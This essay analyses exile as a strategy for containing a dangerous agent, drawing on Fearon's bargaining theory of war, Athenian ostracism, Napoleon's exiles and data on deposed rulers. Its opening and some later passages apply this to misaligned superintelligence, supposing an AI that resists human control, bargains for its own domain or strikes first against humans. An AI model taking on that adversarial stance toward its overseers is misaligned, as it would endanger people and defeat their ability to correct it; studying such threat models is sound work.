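# Removing a powerful agent from the shared environment as a safety strategy

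## What does removing a powerful agent mean, and when should it prevent conflict?

Removal means moving an agent out of the environment it shares with others, by force or by agreement, without killing it. Governments have long used it on people. Exile sends a person, usually a political figure, out of their country. Penal transportation sends convicts to a distant territory as a punishment, and some states have deported members of criminal groups for similar reasons. More recently, a few writers have proposed removal for advanced artificial intelligence. They worry about misaligned AI, whose aims conflict with those of the people it affects, and most of all about misaligned superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. People might be unable to control such a system or to destroy it without heavy losses, but it could perhaps go to outer space or into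 an isolated computer system.

A powerful agent might be removed to a bare place, like a rocky island with a garrison and a supply ship, where it lives on what others choose to send. It might instead be given a separate resource domain, a place where it can live and pursue its aims without drawing on what others use. If the destination is an isolated computer system, its permeability also matters, meaning how far events inside it can affect the outside world and vice versa. Any destination where people already live carries a risk of displacement, in which the threat moves there with the agent.

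Forced removal requires the others to be stronger than the agent, at least for long enough to capture it and take it away. Agreed removal does not, but the agent has to prefer leaving. That depends on its outside option, which is what it gets if it goes elsewhere without fighting or making a deal. Often it also depends on a safe exit, a promise of safety that persuades a powerful agent to give up its position and leave. For example, a neighbouring government can offer a villa to a dictator whose loyal army prevents anyone from forcing him out. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, describes agreed removal for AI, with an "exit option" away from Earth as an alternative to submitting to human control or fighting to end it.

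### Destroying, confining or sharing power

Destroying the agent is the obvious alternative, and it is permanent if it succeeds, but with states it often succeeds only partly. *Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* (2026) argues that even the harshest defeats, such as foreign-imposed regime change or the death of the state, reduce a loser's capacity to fight, but probably only temporarily.

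Confinement keeps the agent inside the shared environment, under guard. This suits a weak agent, but the guards of a strong one must always stay stronger than it is, and the agent keeps all its reasons for breaking out.

The others could also give the agent a share of power, but civil wars suggest that this is hard. In *Civil war termination*, Fearon and Laitin (2008) found very little power-sharing where the rebels wanted the central government. Among conflicts that began and ended after 1945, the median civil war lasted about seven years and the median war between states less than three months. Fearon and Laitin attribute this to promises that neither side can make believable. Partners in a joint government cannot credibly promise not to seize all of it, and whoever seizes it cannot credibly promise to spare the loser. Fearon and Laitin call a rebel group "viable" if fighting on is worth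 more to it than getting nothing. A group can be viable with quite a small chance of winning in any given period, provided the government's chance of a decisive victory is also small. Because a viable loser who survives cannot credibly promise to stop fighting, a winner who kills one may be acting from "prudence rather than passion".

In their model, the winner would prefer not to eliminate the loser if the loser could make a binding commitment never to return to war. Because the loser cannot make that commitment, removal tries to prevent another war through physical distance.

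In the same model, however, the winner no longer wants to eliminate the loser when doing so is too difficult, perhaps because the rebels have excellent terrain to retreat to. It can then credibly promise to keep giving the other side a share big enough to keep the peace. So the others may be able to live with an agent that is too difficult to destroy, rather than exile it. This arrangement is most fragile when the agent is growing, since a share that kept the peace last year may not satisfy an agent that is now twice as strong.

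### Why a deal should exist, and how it fails

This work on civil wars builds on a more general theory of war that the political scientist Fearon (1995) set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is destructive, so two sides that could foresee its result would both be better off agreeing to that result in advance. The theory tries to explain why rational leaders fight anyway.

Fearon treats war as a costly lottery. If the stake is worth 1, side A wins with probability p, and fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, then war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. These values add up to less than 1, which leaves a surplus to bargain over. If both sides are risk-neutral, both prefer any division that gives A between p − a and p + b. In his example, two players can either split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both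 prefer any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31.

The result holds only if the sides can divide what they are fighting over. Exiled rulers tend to want a throne, which is hard to divide. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because states can usually add side payments or link one issue to another. Lotteries are another option, and Mafia dons have apparently used them to allocate construction contracts. But Fearon grants that having two princes take turns as king of Spain would have been unworkable.

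He puts more weight on two other obstacles. One is hidden information. If both players in the $100 game feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split can satisfy them both. Talking may not correct their estimates, because each gains by appearing stronger than it is and so neither has much reason to believe the other. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had the better information, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe its claims about how good its forces were, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects such misjudgements to be especially likely between people and AI systems, because AI abilities are hard to measure and the two sides have no past wars to learn from.

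The other obstacle is the commitment problem. It is hard to strike a bargain when one side will later be able to gain by breaking it, even if neither side is mistaken about anything. In Fearon's simplest example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce an agreement, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

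A version closer to removal concerns territory. Land is often a source of military strength as well as something to fight over, so ceding some to keep the peace can make the other side strong enough to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for further concessions, and the Winter War followed. Letting a dangerous agent leave for a rich domain of its own is a similar concession, possibly a very large one. Fearon notes, however, that if the sides can trade land in small enough slices, they can keep adjusting and need not fight. A departure in stages might therefore be safer than one in a single step.

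Fearon's theory is more useful for identifying where war is a risk than for predicting particular wars, which it doesn't do. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, presents his conditions as necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining any single war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

### What distance does

Sending an agent away changes the odds in that lottery. The economist Kenneth Boulding gave the classic account of how this happens in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). As Pickering (2012) explains in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, Boulding held that a state is strongest at home and loses strength as it moves away from its borders. He called this the loss-of-strength gradient and summed it up as "the further, the weaker". Distance does not protect a state if its opponent is stronger even on that state's home ground.

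The pattern appears in data on wars between states. Pickering built ten measures of the distance between states and tested them on 553,274 yearly observations of pairs of states from 1946 to 2001, 294 of which included war. He concludes that distance is still an important variable and that each of the ten measures can be significant. This is weaker support for removal than it looks, because states far apart find it harder to reach each other but also have less to quarrel about, and a correlation can easily mix the two effects. Removing an agent adds distance but doesn't settle a quarrel that already exists.

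Miles may also be the wrong unit. *War Without Pain, and Other Models*, Schelling's 1963 review of Boulding's book, pointed out that measuring distance in transport costs makes a separate gradient unnecessary. Cheaper transport then brings the exile closer even if nobody moves. By 1965 Boulding was writing of "an enormous increase in the range of the deadly projectile", in a passage quoted by Military Wiki. Schelling also objected that Boulding's model contains no uncertainty, so it cannot account for a gamble on quick victory like Germany's in 1914, and that a model with only two countries probably cannot explain how the Americans won their independence. Scholars still use the gradient, and *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that those who forget it misread relative power.

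It is unclear what distance would mean in a conflict between AI and people. Goldstein finds no obvious counterpart to the gradient, because the computers may be inside human cities and much of the fighting may be digital. One of his suggestions is to create a physical state for AI systems, in a place such as Antarctica, so that war and peace could depend on its borders.

### A test for whether the exile stays away

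Combining the costly lottery with the gradient gives a simple test. Let V be what the removed agent would gain from a successful attack, beyond what it already has in its new home. Let p be its chance of success, and let c be what it gives up by attacking, whether or not it succeeds, in the same units as V. An attack is worth pV − c on average and staying put is worth zero, so the agent stays away if pV is less than c. The expression pV − c is Fearon's value of war for side A, with the stake set at V instead of 1.

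Some invented numbers show how it behaves.

| Situation | p | V | c | Value of attacking (pV − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.6 | 100 | 15 | +45 |
| Just after removal | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | −10 |
| The exile has grown stronger | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | +20 |
| The exile is weak but afraid | 0.2 | 160 | 30 | +2 |

Before removal, the agent lives among the others, has a better than even chance of winning a fight, and would lose little by attacking. War is still avoidable. If each side would lose 15 by fighting, both prefer any settlement that gives the agent between 45 and 75, but each has to trust the other to keep to it. Removal, when it works, is attractive because an attack would then leave the agent 10 worse off, so it stays away without being given anything or promising anything.

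Distance prevents an attack in this example only because it both lowers the agent's chances and doubles the cost. An attack would still have yielded 5 if distance had lowered the chances but left the cost at 15, and 30 if it had only doubled the cost. Some experimental evidence supports the role of cost. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* extends Boulding's gradient and tests the result in an experiment that varied the fixed cost of entering a conflict. Higher fixed costs made separate, exclusive territories more likely.

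The test assumes that the agent is neutral about risk and would lose only c if its attack failed. But a defeated exile might also lose its new home. Schelling remarks that the Vikings, who were not easy to pacify anywhere, seem to have been most peaceable where they had homes and families they could not move. If the agent would also lose a home worth L in defeat, the value of attacking falls to pV − (1 − p)L − c. The exile in the third row, with even odds, would then stay put if L were above 40. This is a reason to want the exile to prosper, but only if the others can reach its home and take it, and the distance that keeps the exile away also makes that harder.

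### Why plentiful resources are not enough

Much of the appeal of a separate resource domain is that an agent with everything it needs seems to have no reason to come back. In the test, resources elsewhere should lower V, by an amount that depends on what the agent wants. V may fall a long way if the agent wants land, food or energy, but it will fall very little if the agent wants to rule a particular country, as Napoleon wanted to rule France when he was exiled to Elba.

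*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) addresses the same question with a bargaining model of people and AI. Mohseni accepts that an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything people have could leave them no worse off than before. But an AI with insatiable goals can always use more, so it wants what people have as well as what it already holds, and V stays above zero however rich the new domain becomes.

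Resources also make the agent stronger. In the third row of the table, the exile has built up its domain and its chance of success has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, so an attack that would have lost it 10 now yields 20. For the domain to prevent an attack at that level of strength, V has to fall below 60. A rich place of exile helps if its resources satisfy the agent faster than they strengthen it, which nothing guarantees. In a bare place, the exile stays weak but keeps every reason to return, and somebody has to go on guarding and feeding it.

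Fear can lead an exile to attack even when it stays weak. Suppose its chance of success is still 0.2, but it expects the people it left to come after it. A successful attack would now bring safety as well as the original prize. If safety is worth another 60, V rises from 100 to 160 and an attack has an expected net gain of 2. That gain is small, but the value of p above which an attack is worthwhile has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.19. Giving the exile more resources would not reduce its fear, and it would then have more to lose.

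### Why those left behind may want to strike first

Its fear may be well founded, because the others can make the same calculation. Suppose they hold a stake of 100, each side would lose 30 by fighting a war, and the winner takes the whole stake. While the exile's chance of winning is 0.2, a war is worth 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50 to the others. Once its chance has grown to 0.5, a war is worth only 20 to them, and the exile can press its demands until they have little more than 20 left. Unless the quiet years in between are worth more than 30 to them, attacking at once looks better than waiting. Yet both sides would do better if the exile stayed away for good. The others would keep their 100, and the exile would avoid a war that, at this stage, is worth −10 to it. But even if the exile sincerely intends to stay away, it cannot guarantee that it will still do so once it is stronger.

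Fearon derives the general condition under which a declining side does better by attacking now. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning a war goes from p₁ now to p₂ in the next period and stays there. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight both sides give to the next period relative to the present one, and let b be the harm war does to the declining side, in units where full control for one period is worth 1. The condition is δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)². A larger rise in the rival's strength favours attack, as does more patience (a higher δ). In this model, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, not a future invasion.

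Mohseni finds the same problem in AI development. People who expect a worse bargain from a more capable and independent AI may halt its development early, even when some later division would have left both sides better off. A promise that the AI could not break would prevent this loss, and people have the best chance of securing one while they still have leverage. Goldstein adds that a rising power may foresee the preventive attack and strike first, which is how an exiled agent can end up in the case described in the fourth row of the table. Potapov concedes that, in the case of space, people and the AI may both be unable to make their peaceful intentions credible.

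Distance gives the exile some protection. Attackers have to cross the same distance to strike it, so their chance of success may be well below 0.8, and in the example above a strike is no longer worthwhile once that chance falls to one half. Fearon's model also implies that when defending is easier than attacking, there is a wider range of peaceful bargains that both sides will keep. If removal leaves each side strong at home and weak abroad, both have less to gain from attacking first.

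People may not judge the danger coolly. *The Damocles Delusion* reports survey experiments in China and the United States in which respondents imagined leading a country while a neighbour acquired new weapons. Those leading a powerful country saw the neighbour as more threatening than those leading a weaker one. Answering a survey is very different from ordering an attack, but a side that has forced an agent into exile was the powerful one at the time, so it may also see the agent as more threatening than a weaker side would.

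Fearon's historical case is more reassuring. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power and ran grave risks because of it, yet they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. He thinks the preventive motive made war more likely in combination with other causes, but did not produce it alone. He also argues that a rising side can sometimes avoid attack by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they let their rivals take compensating gains. An exile could likewise leave part of its domain unused, though it would lose some of what made the place worth going to.

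## How did Athens and Napoleon's enemies use exile, and how well did it work?

In the fifth century BC, Athenians could send one man a year away for ten years without accusing him of anything. Under this practice, called ostracism, the exile kept his property and knew when he could come home. He therefore had less reason than most exiles to fear the people he left behind, and he stood to lose more if he attacked them.

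### How ostracism worked

Each winter, the assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism. Nobody pressed charges or nominated candidates (Kuokkanen, *Ostracism, Inner Change and the Dynamics of Reintegration in Classical Athens*). If the assembly voted yes, the ostracism followed some weeks later. The Athenian historian Philochorus describes it in a fragment collected by John Paul Adams of California State University, Northridge. Officials fenced off the marketplace, leaving ten entrances. Citizens entered by tribe, and each handed over, face down, a potsherd (an *ostrakon*) on which he had scratched a name.

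Ancient writers disagree about whether the threshold of 6,000 applied to all the votes cast or to the votes against one man. In Plutarch's *Life of Aristides*, the officials first counted all the sherds and voided the vote if there were fewer than 6,000. Otherwise, the man with the most votes was exiled. Philochorus seems to require 6,000 votes against one man, which is much harder to reach. Under Plutarch's rule, if four rivals split 6,000 votes almost evenly, about 1,500 could be enough to exile one of them. Most modern scholars follow Plutarch. Węcowski (2022), in *Athenian ostracism and its original purpose*, argues that there was no threshold and that a later writer borrowed the figure from the assembly rules of his own day, but the book's reviewer in *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* finds this too speculative.

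The man with the most votes had ten days to settle his affairs before leaving for ten years without his family. He kept his property and its income. He could not take part in politics or lawsuits while he was away, but he remained a citizen and regained these rights on his return. Kuokkanen cites the scholar David Mirhady, who takes a less kindly view of these terms because the city could use the family and property left behind to control the exile.

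### Replacing a worse kind of exile

The Athenians used ostracism sparingly. Kuokkanen counts between nine and fifteen cases from 487 to about 415 BC, five of them in the 480s.

Forsdyke (2005), in *Exile, Ostracism, and Democracy*, explains ostracism as a response to an earlier pattern of exile. In Mytilene, Megara, Samos and Corinth, as in early Athens, leading families fought for power and the winners drove out the losers, who often found allies abroad, came back and drove out the winners. Around 508 BC, after a popular uprising, the reformer Cleisthenes gave Athens a more democratic constitution, and Forsdyke argues that the people then took over decisions about exile along with other political power. They removed at most one man a year, whereas the old factions had expelled whole groups of opponents. They also left him little reason to raise an army, and some men resumed distinguished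 careers after returning from ostracism. Forsdyke argues that the yearly vote on whether to hold an ostracism mattered even when the people voted no, because it reminded the leading families that ordinary citizens could intervene in their quarrels.

The evidence for the contrast in mildness is strong, but the evidence for a sharp break between old and new is weaker. By Forsdyke's own account, the tyrant Pisistratus, who ruled Athens before the democracy, let many of his enemies stay in the city. The book's reviewer in *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* finds the overall argument convincing but thinks Forsdyke too readily dismisses reports of ordinary people taking part in the politics of other early cities. If those reports are true, Athens was less of an exception. Mass banishment returned in 404 BC under the Thirty, an oligarchy that took power about a decade after the last ostracism. That fits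 the idea that ostracism had been preventing something worse, but Athens had also just lost a long war to Sparta, which is enough to explain a good deal of violence.

Ancient writers explained ostracism more simply, as a result of the fear of another tyrant. Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, which one of his pupils may have written, describes the law as a precaution against men in high office, since Pisistratus had used his position as a general and popular leader to seize power. The first man the Athenians ostracised was his relative Hipparchus. For three years they ostracised friends of the tyrants, and then they began to remove anyone who seemed too powerful. Forsdyke rejects this explanation, partly because Athens had much harsher laws against tyranny and partly because a popular would-be tyrant could have turned the vote against someone else. The reviewer has a good answer to the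 first point, which is that the harsher laws applied only after an attempted coup and were useless if it succeeded. Ostracism needed no offence, so the Athenians could use it early. The two explanations are also compatible, because tyrants tended to come out of the elite feuds that Forsdyke describes.

Węcowski thinks the threat of ostracism mattered more than the exile itself. A politician might call for an ostracism to get rid of a rival, but the vote might fall on him instead. Politicians were therefore better off keeping their quarrels mild enough that nobody wanted to risk a vote. Węcowski takes the small number of ostracisms, and the law's disuse for nearly a century after 415, as signs that the threat worked. That is hard to test, because an institution that had stopped mattering would leave the same record. The reviewer objects that showing how ostracism worked does not show why it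 was created by Cleisthenes, who may just have had a particular enemy in mind.

The potsherds suggest that voters had various reasons. Archaeologists have found roughly 10,500, and the few with comments are often personal. Voters called the aristocrat Megacles a lover of silver and complained about his horses and his new hairstyle. Kuokkanen concludes that Athenians used ostracism on men who broke the community's norms, and expected the time away to improve them. Kuokkanen also passes on an objection to Forsdyke, that a procedure available only once a year was an odd way to deal with a sudden crisis. According to a review of Węcowski's book by Classics for All, a British classics-teaching charity, the historian de Ste Croix thought the proper target was a politician who led the opposition to the majority on some crucial matter. Ostracism could serve all these purposes because voters never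 had to give a reason.

### Aristides

The Athenians ostracised Aristides, known as "the Just", in about 482 BC. He was the chief rival of Themistocles, who wanted Athens to build a large fleet. Plutarch tells of a voter who could not write and, not recognising Aristides, asked him to put "Aristides" on his potsherd. The man's only complaint was that he was tired of hearing Aristides called the Just. Aristides wrote the name and handed the potsherd back.

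He went to Aegina, an island in the gulf just off Athens. Other exiles of the 480s went there too, according to *Residential Restrictions on the Athenian Ostracized* (Figueira, 1987). They seem to have gathered around a bronze ox, probably in the marketplace, where they could meet Athenians visiting on business, and the habit gave rise to a proverb. Athens and Aegina were at war for part of this time.

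As the Persian king Xerxes prepared to invade Greece, the Athenians recalled everyone they had ostracised. Plutarch says this was mainly because they feared that Aristides would join the Persians and take many citizens with him. Aristides instead supported Themistocles throughout the war, and before the battle of Salamis he slipped through the Persian ships at night to warn the Greeks that they were surrounded.

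Figueira draws attention to the position Athens was in, though the story is usually told as one about one man's character. Aristides still had influence at home because boats constantly travelled between Athens and his place of exile. The Athenians could not push him further away without help from Aegina, and he might flee to the Persians if they frightened him, so bringing him home was their safest option.

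At the same time, they made a new rule about where future exiles could live, and anyone who broke it permanently lost his civic rights. In the surviving text of the *Athenian Constitution*, exiles had to live between two capes, Geraestus and Scyllaeum. Philochorus seems to have said instead that they had to stay beyond Geraestus, and Figueira argues that a copyist dropped a "not" from the *Athenian Constitution*. Węcowski hesitantly prefers to keep the text as it stands. Figueira's version fits better with where later exiles went, since Themistocles lived in Argos, Hyperbolus on Samos and the general Cimon probably near the Dardanelles. On Figueira's reading, the Athenians worried more about how easily an exile could stay in contact with Athens than about how far away he lived. He could live at Plataea, a short way inland, but not at a port across the gulf with regular boats to Athens.

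Cimon, ostracised in about 461, also shows what Athens gained by keeping its exiles loyal. He came to the battle of Tanagra and offered to fight for Athens, but the generals sent him away. The Athenians lost and soon recalled him. The historian Theopompus, in another fragment in Adams's collection, says that Cimon had been gone less than five years and that the Athenians wanted him to make peace with Sparta.

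### Themistocles

Themistocles had persuaded the Athenians to build the fleet that won at Salamis. Around 471 they ostracised him too. Plutarch and others blame envy and his high opinion of himself, and one surviving potsherd has his name on it with the words "on account of honour".

Themistocles settled in Argos, a rival of Sparta, and travelled around the Peloponnese. He might have come home after ten years, as others did. But the Spartans accused him of plotting with Persia, and the Athenians agreed to send men to arrest him. He fled, first to Corcyra and eventually to the Persian court, where he offered the king his services. According to the Athenian historian Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, he became more influential there than any Greek before him. Thucydides also records that the king made him governor of Magnesia, in what is now western Turkey, which brought in fifty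 talents a year.

This looks like displacement, since Themistocles, a brilliant Greek commander, ended up working for Greece's most powerful enemy, but the threat never materialized. Plutarch repeats a story that Themistocles poisoned himself when the Persian king called on him to act against the Greeks, though other ancient accounts say he died of an illness. He also went to Persia only after the Athenians charged him with treason, not when they ostracized him for ten years. The charge left him no safe way home, so he had little to lose by changing sides.

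### Hyperbolus

The Athenians last used ostracism sometime between 417 and 415 BC, against the politician Hyperbolus. Nicias and Alcibiades, the two most powerful men in the city, disagreed over whether to go to war, and one of them seemed certain to be exiled. In Plutarch's account, they combined their supporters to ostracise Hyperbolus instead. The people felt that this had made a mockery of ostracism, and they never used it again. Plutarch also mentions a version from the philosopher Theophrastus, in which Alcibiades made the deal with Phaeax rather than Nicias.

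Thucydides, who lived through these years, mentions no deal. He says the Athenians ostracised Hyperbolus because he was "a rascal and a disgrace to the city", not because they feared his influence. In 411 a group plotting against the democracy killed him on Samos, with the help of an Athenian general. Exile had made him easier to kill and had removed neither Nicias nor Alcibiades.

Historians disagree about why ostracism stopped. Forsdyke doubts that anyone rigged the vote, and Węcowski's reviewer points out that Aristophanes treats Hyperbolus as a leading politician, which would make him a more likely target. Some scholars think the courts replaced ostracism, since around this time Athenians began to prosecute each other for proposing unlawful decrees. If Plutarch is right, however, the episode exposed a weakness in ostracism. A vote can remove one powerful man when the others are content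 to see him go, but two powerful men who cooperate may be able to get someone else exiled instead.

### Napoleon on Elba

When the allied rulers defeated Napoleon in 1814, he still had troops around him at Fontainebleau, near Paris, although his marshals refused to go on fighting. The allies wanted to end the war quickly, so they offered him a safe exit. Under the Treaty of Fontainebleau of 11 April, he gave up the French throne and received the island of Elba to rule for life. He kept the title of emperor and could bring 400 volunteers as a guard. France was to pay him 2 million francs a year, half of which would eventually go to his wife, Marie Louise.

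Austria, Prussia and Russia signed the treaty, but the money had to come from the new French king, Louis XVIII, who had every reason to resent paying it and never did. Tsar Alexander of Russia complained to the French, without result. Napoleon had brought several million francs with him, but he was spending much faster than Elba's mines and taxes could replace. His wife and son stayed in Austria. He heard rumours that the allies might move him to the Azores or St Helena, and their diplomats meeting at Vienna had in fact discussed it.

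Nobody on Elba had the job of stopping Napoleon from leaving. A British colonel, Neil Campbell, lived there as an observer. While Campbell was away in Italy, Napoleon sailed on 26 February 1815 with about a thousand men and landed in the south of France three days later. Regiments sent to arrest him joined him instead. Louis XVIII fled, and Napoleon entered Paris on 20 March without fighting a battle.

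The allies declared Napoleon an outlaw and went to war. His second reign, the Hundred Days, ended after his defeat at Waterloo on 18 June. More than 40,000 men were killed or wounded in that battle, and more than 20,000 at Ligny two days earlier. Under the peace that followed, France had to pay 700 million francs in reparations, 350 times the annual pension that Louis had not paid.

### Napoleon on St Helena

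This time the allies made no bargain with Napoleon. He hoped to sail to America, but British ships blocked his way and he surrendered to one of them. The allies agreed that he was their common prisoner and left Britain to guard him. The British sent him to St Helena, a small island in the South Atlantic, and put a garrison on Ascension, the nearest land, in case anyone tried to use it for a rescue.

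| | Elba, 1814–15 | St Helena, 1815–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | About 10 km from Italy and three days' sail from France | About 1,900 km from Africa and ten weeks' sail from England |
| Guards | None with orders to hold him, and about 1,000 soldiers of his own | More than 2,000 British soldiers and a naval squadron |
| Income | An unpaid pension, his savings and the island's revenue | About £12,000 a year from Britain for his household |
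| Legal status | Ruler of the island, with the title of emperor | Prisoner of the allies, whom the British called "General Bonaparte" |
| Contact with supporters | Visitors, letters and newspapers | A governor who read his letters and controlled his visitors |
| Conditions in France | An unpopular king, a resentful army and no foreign troops | An allied occupation until 1818, and a king who had disbanded the old army |
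| Outcome | He left after ten months and retook France | He died there after five and a half years |

Estimates of what Britain spent guarding Napoleon on St Helena vary, but they run to hundreds of thousands of pounds a year, many times what it spent on the prisoner himself. An officer had to confirm twice a day that he was still there. He never escaped, but members of his household smuggled letters out, and the memoirs they published after his death helped keep Bonapartism alive. In 1848 French voters chose his nephew as president.

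### What made the difference?

Almost everything in the table could explain why Napoleon escaped from Elba but not from St Helena. Distance and guards are the most obvious explanations. The unpaid pension is another. Napoleon's government later listed it among the breaches that had released him from the treaty, but he would have wanted a grievance to justify his return whether or not the pension had motivated it. Fear of a worse exile may have mattered more to him than money. He also knew on Elba, from visitors and newspapers, how unhappy the French army was, whereas on St Helena he could not have followed events so closely or acted on them in time.

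Napoleon could escape Elba because the guards were missing and the crossing was short, but whether the king's soldiers joined him after he landed depended on the state of France. A landing in 1816, with allied troops in the country, would probably have failed even if he had come from Elba.

But the two exiles differ in every row of the table, so historians can't tell which differences kept Napoleon on St Helena. Guards alone might have kept him on Elba, and so might paying his pension. Distance alone might have kept him on St Helena, in which case Britain wasted most of what it spent on soldiers. The allies sensibly changed everything at once because the first exile had failed. Napoleon's own position had also changed, since by October 1815 he had lost a second war and most of the army that might have followed him. He died at 51, before anyone could see whether the arrangement would have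 lasted.

Aristides, in exile from Athens on Aegina, was as close to home as Napoleon was on Elba. He was unguarded and in easy contact with his supporters, yet he came back as an ally. So a short distance does not by itself bring an exile back as an enemy. Aristides had his income, his citizenship and a date of return, and the Athenians had honoured these terms. But he had never ruled Athens and had no throne to recover, so good terms might have done much less to keep Napoleon on Elba.

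## What happens to a country after its ruler goes into exile?

Political scientists have assembled records of dozens of modern rulers who lost power and went abroad, because Aristides and Napoleon left on very different terms and two cases can't show what usually happens. Most of the rulers in these records came home, and many went back into politics.

### How many exiled rulers come back

*The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* (Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa, 2022) covers 91 leaders who went into exile between 1970 and 2014 after a coup, a revolt or some other upheaval. Of these, 53 returned, about 25 died abroad and about 13 were still in exile when the count ended. Those who returned had been away for an average of 2,416 days (about 6.6 years), but Alfredo Ovando Candia of Bolivia spent only one day in exile, in the Argentine embassy, and Goukouni Oueddei of Chad was away for 27 years.

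| What happened | Share | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Returned home | 58% | All 91 leaders |
| Influenced politics at home from abroad | Almost half | All 91 leaders |
| Still led a political party after leaving | About a quarter | All 91 leaders |
| Faced prosecution at home | About a third | All 91 leaders |
| Received an amnesty | 18% | All 91 leaders |
| Moved to another host country | About a third | All 91 leaders |
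| Returned with the home country's permission | More than 70% | The 53 who returned |
| Regained a public office | 58% | The 53 who returned |
| Became head of state again | 19% | The 53 who returned |

An exile counted as influential only if he got a real response from the government or from his supporters, for example by negotiating, intervening in an election or giving instructions for a coup. Merely denouncing the new government in the press was not enough.

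The figures for regaining power are less clear. Kubota and colleagues write that 58% of the returned leaders regained public office and "an additional 19%" became head of state. The ten heads of state may be separate from the roughly 31 leaders who regained office, or included among them. Either way, about one in nine of the original 91 led their countries again.

Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa later published the dataset in a journal article, *Life after exile* (2025), which concludes that most exiled leaders eventually return home and resume power. The 2022 figures support a weaker claim, since between 31 and 41 of the 91 leaders regained some office, which is a majority of those who returned home but not of all who left. Even so, a government that expects exile to end a ruler's career will often be wrong. *Returning home to politics* (2026), which examines when ousted leaders regain political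 roles, similarly criticizes scholars for tending to treat exile as permanent removal from domestic politics.

Returning is also different from attacking. More than 70% of the returning leaders had permission, so at most about 15 of the 91 came home without it. In some cases, that permission may have come from an exile's allies after they retook power. But some returns are hard to count as failures of exile. After a coup drove President Makarios III out of Cyprus in 1974, he put his case to the UN Security Council. He was back as president five months later, after the regime that ousted him had fallen.

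### Does the exile cause the trouble?

In *I'll Be Back?*, Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023) argue that a ruler's exile makes the country less stable, because the ruler can go on disturbing politics at home. They accept, however, that exile can coax violent or unpopular leaders out of power.

An exiled ruler can still intervene directly in his country's politics. François Bozizé, a former president of the Central African Republic, set up a political organisation in Benin, worked with regional leaders back home and pressed the government to let him return. Other exiles have money to pay fighters, or a host government that wants its neighbour weakened.

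An exile can also cause trouble without doing anything. His supporters may refuse to settle with the new government because they expect him back. The new government may expect him back too, and purge his officers or arrest his followers, which gives them a reason to rebel. People can therefore start fighting over the chance that he will attack, even if an attack isn't worthwhile for him under the simple test for whether an exile stays away.

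Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch test the argument with their Leaders in Exile dataset. They first compare countries, and find that those with a former ruler in exile tend to have more civil conflict, coups and protests. By itself this comparison is weak evidence, because rulers mostly flee countries that are already unstable. A country that has just had a revolution would probably have more coups than its neighbours even if its former ruler had vanished.

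They therefore also compare countries whose leaders escaped into exile with countries whose leaders were killed. Countries in both groups lost a ruler, often violently, but only those in the first group have a living ex-ruler abroad. The countries with exiled leaders were again less stable.

This comparison between rulers who escaped and rulers who were killed is much better, but some selection bias probably remains because escape doesn't depend only on luck. A ruler with loyal officers, foreign friends and money overseas is more likely to escape, and the same officers and money could fuel a rebellion whether he lived or died. Enemies who catch and kill a ruler may also control the country more firmly than enemies who let him escape. Both would make exile look more harmful than it is. The bias could also run in the other direction, because killing a ruler can enrage his followers and make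 the country less stable.

If the finding holds, it supports Fearon and Laitin's claim about civil wars that a winner who kills a defeated rival may be acting prudently. But killing a ruler is often not an option. When he still has an army, his opponents can offer him exile or keep fighting, and comparing exiled rulers with dead ones doesn't measure the harm the extra fighting would have done. A ruler's death also doesn't guarantee peace. Libyan rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi in October 2011, and Libya was back in civil war by 2014.

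### Why rulers may fight on without a safe exit

The Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, who was responsible for several hundred thousand deaths, fled in 1979 as Ugandan dissidents and Tanzanian troops marched on Kampala. He lived out his life in comfort in Saudi Arabia. Gaddafi was in a similar position in 2011, and several states offered him sanctuary, but he fought until the rebels killed him.

The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric explains the difference through the commitment problem. An opposition cannot credibly promise to spare a ruler who steps down, but a third country can solve this by putting him out of the opposition's reach. Exile therefore protects the ruler as well as the people he threatens. Without that protection, he may keep fighting for a small chance of winning rather than step down and face a large chance of prison or death.

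Exile works as a solution only if the host country keeps its promise. In October 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, while he was visiting London. He went home in 2000 without a trial, but he was the first former leader arrested in a foreign country for international crimes, and other rulers could infer that they might be arrested abroad too. In *The Price of Justice*, an early version of work he later published, Krcmaric (2014) treats the arrest as a shock to rulers' beliefs about retirement abroad. If those beliefs affect whether rulers choose exile, rulers responsible for atrocities should have stopped going into exile after 1998, while other rulers should have continued as before.

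To test this, he recorded whether each leader went into exile in each year from 1960 to 2010. He called leaders "culpable" from the year their government began a campaign that deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants. The analysis adjusts for democracy, closeness to the West, the intensity of any war, and attempts to overthrow the government.

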